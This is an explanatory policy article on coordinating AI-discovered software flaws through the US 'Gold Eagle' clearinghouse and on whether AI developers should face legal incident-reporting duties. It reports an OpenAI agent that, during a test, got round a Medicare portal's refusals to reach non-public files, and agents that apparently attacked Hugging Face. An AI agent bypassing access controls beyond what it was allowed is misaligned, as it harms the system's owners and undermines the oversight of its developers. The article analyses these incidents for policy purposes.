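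Jay Gazlay, who leads CISA's work on vulnerabilities, went further in October, saying that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He advised agencies to focus on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers have exploited. Microsoft's figures seem to support him. By October, the company had disclosed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, and CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited ones that year, according to Hackaday. But past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, because attackers used to need scarce experts to write exploits. Firms have also told Britain's FCA that frontier models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

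The rate of 200 patches a week is far too low for some software makers and far too high for others. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, which is over 300 a week. Its September total of nearly 1,000 was about ten times its normal monthly number. A large company can evidently increase its output quickly, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't. Even when a company does, its customers still have to test and install all those fixes.

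### The burden on open-source maintainers

Companies build a lot of open-source code into their products, often without keeping a record of it. In 2021, after attackers exploited a flaw in a free logging tool called Log4j, CISA and many companies spent months finding and repairing the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

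According to Cybersecurity Dive, the volunteers who maintain many of these tools say the number of AI-generated reports has overwhelmed them. It adds that some of the reports are startlingly accurate. These can create more work than the nonsense ones, which maintainers can simply delete.

In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, written shortly after the launch, Moussouris cites Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported. Software makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws, or about 6%. She also complains that Anthropic had stopped updating the record in May, so the true number of patches was probably higher, though the backlog was clearly large.

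A clearinghouse could help most where the same person checks reports and repairs flaws. Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and receives eight reports a week, each of which takes an hour to check. That leaves two hours a week for repairs, so if a fix takes four hours, the maintainer completes one every two weeks. If Gold Eagle does all the checking, the maintainer can complete five fixes in two weeks, so better triage brings the end date forward for this program.

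Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about checking is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. If he is right, maintainers need help fixing flaws more than help filtering out false ones. A White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would help fix flaws as well as rank them. That could be the most useful part of Gold Eagle, but the official did not say how many engineers would help, and the White House said the system would use existing government resources.

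Several private groups offer similar help. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates the disclosure of flaws, Chainguard's Athena organises findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Stamos thinks the private sector is doing well enough without the government. Competition may produce better tools, but a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from four organisations, each with its own deadline. Lorenc expects the groups to agree on a flowchart of whom to tell and in what order. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce duplication, but it could add to it until they agree.

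Moussouris wants governments to pay maintainers and to consider making commercial vendors liable for flawed software. Paying maintainers addresses the slow step more directly than a better filter does, and it would help every company that uses the code, including those that never join Gold Eagle.

### What Gold Eagle has produced so far

On the day it launched Gold Eagle, the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The White House didn't name the participating companies, though an official said closed models such as Mythos would help with the search for flaws.

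In August, CISA published a fact sheet and guidance for companies. It advises them to use Gold Eagle for AI-generated reports, VINCE for ordinary ones, and the usual incident channels for an attack in progress. It also recommends automating the ranking of flaws wherever possible. In late July, Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) had listed questions for companies deciding whether to join Gold Eagle, including whether a software maker would have to promise to write a patch and whether it could warn its own customers before Gold Eagle allowed it. CISA's guidance doesn't seem to answer either question.

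On 28 October, Gazlay said that the platform was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but the government doesn't appear to have published how many reports have arrived, how many flaws its staff have confirmed or how many patches have followed. Moussouris had advised officials to measure repair rates, the time to patch and how often flaws return, starting before the programme began. Without that baseline, it will be hard to show that Gold Eagle made a difference, because software makers are patching more flaws anyway. Microsoft, for example, attributes its record months for patches to the use of AI to find bugs.

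Lorenc predicted that few people would report to Gold Eagle first, and that they would turn to it when a flaw needed national coordination. Consistent with this, OpenAI said after its kernel search that it was working with the kernel community to report the flaws and submit patches, starting with the most serious. Direct reporting is usually quicker when one group maintains the code. A clearinghouse is more useful when a flaw affects many makers at once, as did the 16-year-old error that researchers revealed in October in code used by nearly every maker of computer start-up software.

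### A store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris warns that hackers would rather break into one central store of unpatched flaws than into a thousand separate companies. In the example above, the store grows because validation is faster than patching. At 500 validations a week, it contains 4,200 confirmed but unpatched flaws in week 14. At 1,000 a week, it reaches 5,600 in week 7. Faster triage identifies the dangerous flaws sooner, but it also increases the number of unpatched flaws that a thief could steal.

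For now, a stolen list of confirmed flaws with working demonstrations would greatly help a criminal. It will help less as open-weight models improve, because attackers with a good enough model could find many of these flaws themselves, and the list would save them only some time and money. Gold Eagle could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting each demonstration from its records once the software's maker has it, and by letting each analyst see only the cases they are working on.

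Details of a flaw can also leak without a break-in. Those of php2shell leaked a day before the planned announcement, and in November details of a flaw in Java, another widely used programming language, also leaked early. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit php2shell in the hours before the announcement and millions soon afterwards. Each company that Gold Eagle warns before a patch exists could leak the details, but a power company that isn't warned can't protect itself. It may be safer to send instructions for blocking an attack first and withhold the technical details until the patch is ready, though an expert can sometimes work out the flaw from the instructions.

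### Flaws that intelligence agencies may want to keep

The executive order gives the NSA director an advisory role in the clearinghouse. The NSA helps protect American computers, but it also breaks into foreign ones. A flaw in a foreign army's router is useful to the NSA for spying until somebody patches it, but the same model of router may connect an American hospital to the internet.

The US government has a procedure for such cases, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter published in 2017, officials from several agencies, including the NSA, the CIA, Homeland Security and the Treasury, weigh a flaw's value for spying against the danger of leaving it unfixed. If they keep it secret, they are supposed to reconsider once a year. A year is longer than defenders' lead over attackers, and the case for secrecy weakens as others become more likely to find the same flaw.

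Keeping a flaw secret can also cause serious harm. The NSA had a tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. The tool leaked in 2017, and weeks later hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

There is no public evidence that any agency has held back a flaw reported to Gold Eagle. However, Mayer Brown pointed out that the launch announcement didn't say whether everything the programme finds will go to the same recipients in the same way. The NSA could also benefit without blocking a patch. In the example, some flaws wait 35 weeks, and an agency with access to the reports could use those flaws in the meantime.

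SEI's independence is only a partial safeguard against this. Its sponsor is the Department of War, which includes the NSA, and K&L Gates notes that such centres must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. A researcher in Berlin might reasonably decide to contact the software's maker directly. The government could reassure outsiders with a written rule that every valid report must reach the maker within a fixed number of days and that the NSA may use submissions only for defence. An inspector general could check that agencies obey it.

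### Legal protection for submissions

A company that reports an unpatched flaw in its own product creates a record that a customer's lawyer or a regulator would want. Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to report flaws without clearer protection, particularly when no fix exists yet.

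The main protection is the 2015 sharing act, which currently runs until 11 December 2026. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities, so the content of a report should qualify. K&L Gates is less sure about the route, because a report that passes through a university-run platform might not count as sharing with the federal government and might miss the official channel that some of the protections require.

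Critical infrastructure operators can apply to a separate federal programme that shields validated submissions from public-records requests and regulatory use. Wiley Rein suggests that contracts with Gold Eagle's participants could also provide protection, although a contract can't stop an outsider from suing.

Researchers who find flaws have weaker legal protection. Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Any administration can withdraw that policy, and it doesn't stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or companies from suing. VINCE accepts anonymous reports, which protects researchers but makes it harder for the software's maker to ask them questions.

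Congress can settle how long the protection lasts, but the Treasury and CISA can clarify the rest in the meantime. They could publish terms stating that a submission to Gold Eagle counts as sharing with the federal government, and specifying who may read it and whether a regulator can use it. A court might not accept all of these terms, but a company's lawyers would at least know what the government had promised before they approved a submission.

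## Where requests fall short and legal duties begin

On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents got into the systems of Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI reported this on 10 September by emailing a public inbox at the agency. Australia had no law setting a deadline for AI developers to report such incidents, so OpenAI decided when to report it. Voluntary disclosure is less reliable when the company making the disclosure is also at fault.

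### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. When the Medicare statistics portal refused some of the agent's requests, it got round the refusals and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

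In November the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on them for most of the dates below. The contacts on 15 and 22 September also appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays the Guardian's reporting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
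|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the files (19 June in Australia) |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency |
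| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public (23 September in New York, where he was speaking) |

About 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. Legal deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a deadline would have affected only the remaining 29 days. With a 72-hour limit, the notice would have been due by 15 August. To shorten the first 55 days, OpenAI would have had to watch its agents more closely, which a reporting deadline does not require.

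OpenAI explained the delay between discovery and notice by saying that it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. In September, Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites had been "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports, but documents released in November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them. A company can still send an early notice and state in it what is uncertain. Services Australia could have closed the portal in August after reading a single paragraph, and OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

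The government lost time too. After the email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cyber security. Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, admitted that the agency could manage the inbox better, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The inbox also attracts hoaxes. A legal deadline for the sender does little good if nobody is checking for the message. OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell the government, when Marles met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach.

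In OpenAI's favour, it disclosed the intrusion when it could have said nothing, since no Australian agency had noticed. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The company has faced little beyond embarrassment so far. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

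### When the victim speaks first

The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. A law requiring OpenAI to report the incident would not have helped in the four days between disclosure and that finding, because the company didn't know it had anything to report.

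The incident led OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing, and the review uncovered the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might have started that review later. The company also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, which suggests that publicity and alarm can change a developer's behaviour without a law.

Publicity works less well when the developer controls the information. OpenAI discussed another case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said it had to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry still lacked a clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI.

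On 16 September OpenAI published its own standard, along with six incident reports. None covered the Medicare breach, although the company had known about it for at least a month. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice "as soon as possible". Delaying the public notice makes sense because attackers may still be able to exploit the flaw, but there is much less reason to delay a private warning to the organisation that has to repair it.

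### From guidance to orders on US pipelines

The United States has already replaced requests with orders in one sector, pipelines. Before 2021 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, offered pipeline companies voluntary cyber security guidelines and network reviews. Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast, had put off its review. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told Congress that the pandemic and an office move had caused the delay.

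On 7 May 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut down its pipeline for five days to stop the attack from reaching the controls, and petrol stations across the US Southeast ran dry as drivers rushed to fill up. Colonial paid about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered part of it.

TSA issued its first order on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. It required about 100 of the most important operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours and to name a coordinator officials could reach at any time. They also had 30 days to compare their defences with the old guidelines and report the gaps. A second order in July required specific protections against ransomware, a recovery plan and a review of each network's design.

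The second order drew stronger objections. Operators complained that TSA had rushed it and had applied rules suited to office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and valves. The complaint about the rules was reasonable, because restarting a pipeline's controls to install a patch may mean stopping the flow of fuel.

In July 2022 TSA replaced many of the prescribed steps with required outcomes. For example, a pipeline has to be able to keep running if attackers take over the company's office network, but the operator can choose how to separate the pipeline from that network. The operator writes a plan for TSA to approve, then has to follow it and test its defences. TSA had also extended the reporting deadline to 24 hours.

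The evidence of compliance is mixed and mostly concerns paperwork. In September 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general concluded that TSA needed to get better at tracking whether operators had carried out the 2021 orders and at following up when they hadn't. The government doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether pipelines now have fewer or shorter outages. Still, an approved plan is more useful than a promise made at a meeting, because an inspector can compare it with the network. A company in Colonial's position can also no longer cite an office move to postpone its review.

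### What current laws require

Other reporting laws cover far more companies. DORA, the EU law behind the ECB's letter to banks, applies to financial firms, and the EU's NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, water, health and telecoms. The US equivalent for infrastructure is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Three newer laws cover developers of frontier models.

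| Law | Who tells whom | First deadline | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms tell their financial authority | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it | Each EU country sets its own | Applies since January 2025 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large firms tell a national cyber authority or response team | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | For the most critical firms, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Applies through national laws, which were due in October 2024 |
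| CIRCIA | Infrastructure companies tell CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Subpoena, then court action | Final rule not in effect |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models tell the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers tell the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
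| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers tell the state | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

DORA addresses OpenAI's argument that it needed time to check the facts. Suppose a bank notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that its payments have stopped, and determines by 1 p.m. that the incident counts as major. It must send a first notice by 5 p.m., a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. The first notice can be short, so the bank can send it before it understands the attack.

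The EU AI Act is vaguer, but a voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Developers who sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days to report some other kinds of harm.

None of these laws would clearly have made OpenAI warn Services Australia, even if the agency had been in Europe or the United States. DORA, NIS2 and CIRCIA put the main reporting duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, and Services Australia didn't know it had suffered one. The AI laws require the developer to report, but to a public authority and usually about much graver events.

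California's definition, for instance, covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. The EU's covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An agent that reads unpublished health statistics probably falls outside both. But a bank would want to hear about an agent that gets past a website's refusals before the same thing happens to its payment system.

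### Australia changes its mind

Australia might close this gap. Its National AI Plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory controls on high-risk AI and relied on existing laws. The AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared this to regulating drones with road rules, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan, arguing that AI has so many uses that it made sense to look for specific gaps in existing laws before writing new laws. The Medicare breach later exposed such a gap.

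On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate to make frontier developers operating in the country secure their models, allow independent evaluation and notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), though the EU and California already require reports of some incidents.

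The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare breach. One was to consider reporting deadlines for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The breach would be an example of both. The review also suggested a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports.

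However, there is no draft law yet. Piper Alderman points out that the government hasn't said which companies the law would cover, what counts as an incident or what "rapidly" means. Until it decides, if an agent got into another Australian portal, its developer would still have no fixed deadline for reporting it.

### Why a reporting law can take years

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, partly in response to the Colonial Pipeline attack, and left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to write the detailed rules. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National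 Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will take effect early in 2027, almost five years after the law passed.

The proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). It would exempt many small businesses but include some organisations of any size, such as certain hospitals. Companies objected that it covered too many of them, duplicated other reporting rules and collected sensitive details from victims. They also warned that it would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

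CISA may receive more reports than it can use. If one in twenty of the covered organisations submitted one report a year, it would receive about 43 a day. A well-staffed agency could use them to spot a campaign of attacks early, but CISA has lost staff and might only store them.

Some of the delay came from listening to these complaints. CISA planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but postponed them when the Department of Homeland Security ran out of funding. More than 1,200 people took part in the meetings in June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

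TSA needed only 20 days for its first pipeline order because Congress had already let it issue emergency directives without public comment, and because it was dealing with about 100 companies. That speed had a drawback, since TSA had to rewrite much of its second order a year later. Even so, pipelines had binding rules throughout that year, while most other infrastructure companies still have no general federal duty to report attacks to CISA. A government that expects AI-enabled attacks within months would benefit from setting up similar emergency powers in advance.

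### What a duty adds

The clearest benefit of a legal duty is that it covers companies that would otherwise stay silent, such as AI developers and many water companies, which have no equivalent of a bank's supervisor.

A legal duty to report also produces figures that officials can compare. On 9 November CISA introduced a more detailed incident form that uses a standard vocabulary for describing attacks, which should help it link reports from different victims. But the form is voluntary outside the federal government. If reports from hospitals double next year, CISA won't know whether attacks have increased or hospitals have become more willing to report. If every large hospital had to report, an increase would be much stronger evidence that attacks had risen.

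Duties also reduce free-riding. A developer that publishes its incidents looks worse than a rival that hides them, unless both have to report.

### Guarded reports and paperwork

Mandatory reporting can also make companies more guarded. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover it. A developer that stays silent and is found out loses the same $5 million and pays a $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation. Silence therefore costs $600,000 on average, so a purely selfish developer would not report the incident.

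To change that calculation, the fine would have to exceed $45 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could do that, since it would be $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. Alternatively, if legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $2 million, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough.

The Australian parliament's AI committee proposed protection of this kind as one of 46 recommendations in its final report, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). If a company is required to report potential unauthorised activity to certain authorities, regulators could not use that report as grounds for a penalty, though they could still investigate independently and impose one. This seems a fair exchange, provided that a company can't protect itself from every later penalty with a single vague report.

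The example leaves out a company's reputation and its staff's sense of right and wrong. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach even though it faced no deadline and Australia hadn't detected anything. Employees may also talk, which raises the chance of discovery well above 10%. Companies are therefore less tempted to stay silent than in the example, but the temptation grows as the incident gets more serious.

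Rules also encourage box-ticking. A bank can meet DORA's four-hour deadline with a form that contains almost no useful information, and a pipeline company could have taken every measure on a prescribed list without asking whether it could keep fuel flowing. The ESRB also points out that financial firms must follow set procedures for testing and approving changes, which protect stability but can delay repairs and other defensive measures. TSA's shift to requiring outcomes is the best available answer to these problems, though it needs inspectors who know enough to judge whether a plan would work.

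Enforcement matters as much as the wording. CIRCIA will let CISA subpoena information and ask the courts to enforce the subpoena (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026). This will help when a company refuses to answer, but not much when CISA has never heard of the incident.

### Who is asking for rules

Some of the most prominent calls for mandatory rules have come from the companies they would bind. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September. The company emailed Services Australia the same day, California time. Two weeks later, in New York, Albanese announced the breach on the same day that Altman and other heads of AI companies urged the United Nations to regulate AI, WBOI reports.

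These requests may well be sincere, since careful developers lose business to careless ones if nobody sets minimum standards. Rules also suit large companies that can afford compliance staff, and companies risk little by supporting a law whose details haven't been written. In any case, OpenAI called the Australian government in August without a law requiring it to.

British MPs have reached a similar view. In a report on AI safety, the Commons business committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the country's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* adds that developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily and that the institute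 has no statutory power. Much of the best public evidence on frontier models' cyber skills therefore depends on developers continuing to cooperate.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary agreements, such as the framework under the June executive order and the September accord. These are much faster to put in place than a law such as CIRCIA, and the two sides can revise them when a new model makes them obsolete. But a company can stop complying when an agreement becomes inconvenient, which is most likely to happen during an incident like the Medicare breach.

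A government that isn't ready to write a full AI law could start with one narrow duty. A developer that learns its model has entered somebody else's system without permission would have to notify the owner within 72 hours, say what it doesn't yet know, and send a copy of the notice to the national cyber agency. The agency would need staff available day and night to read these notices.
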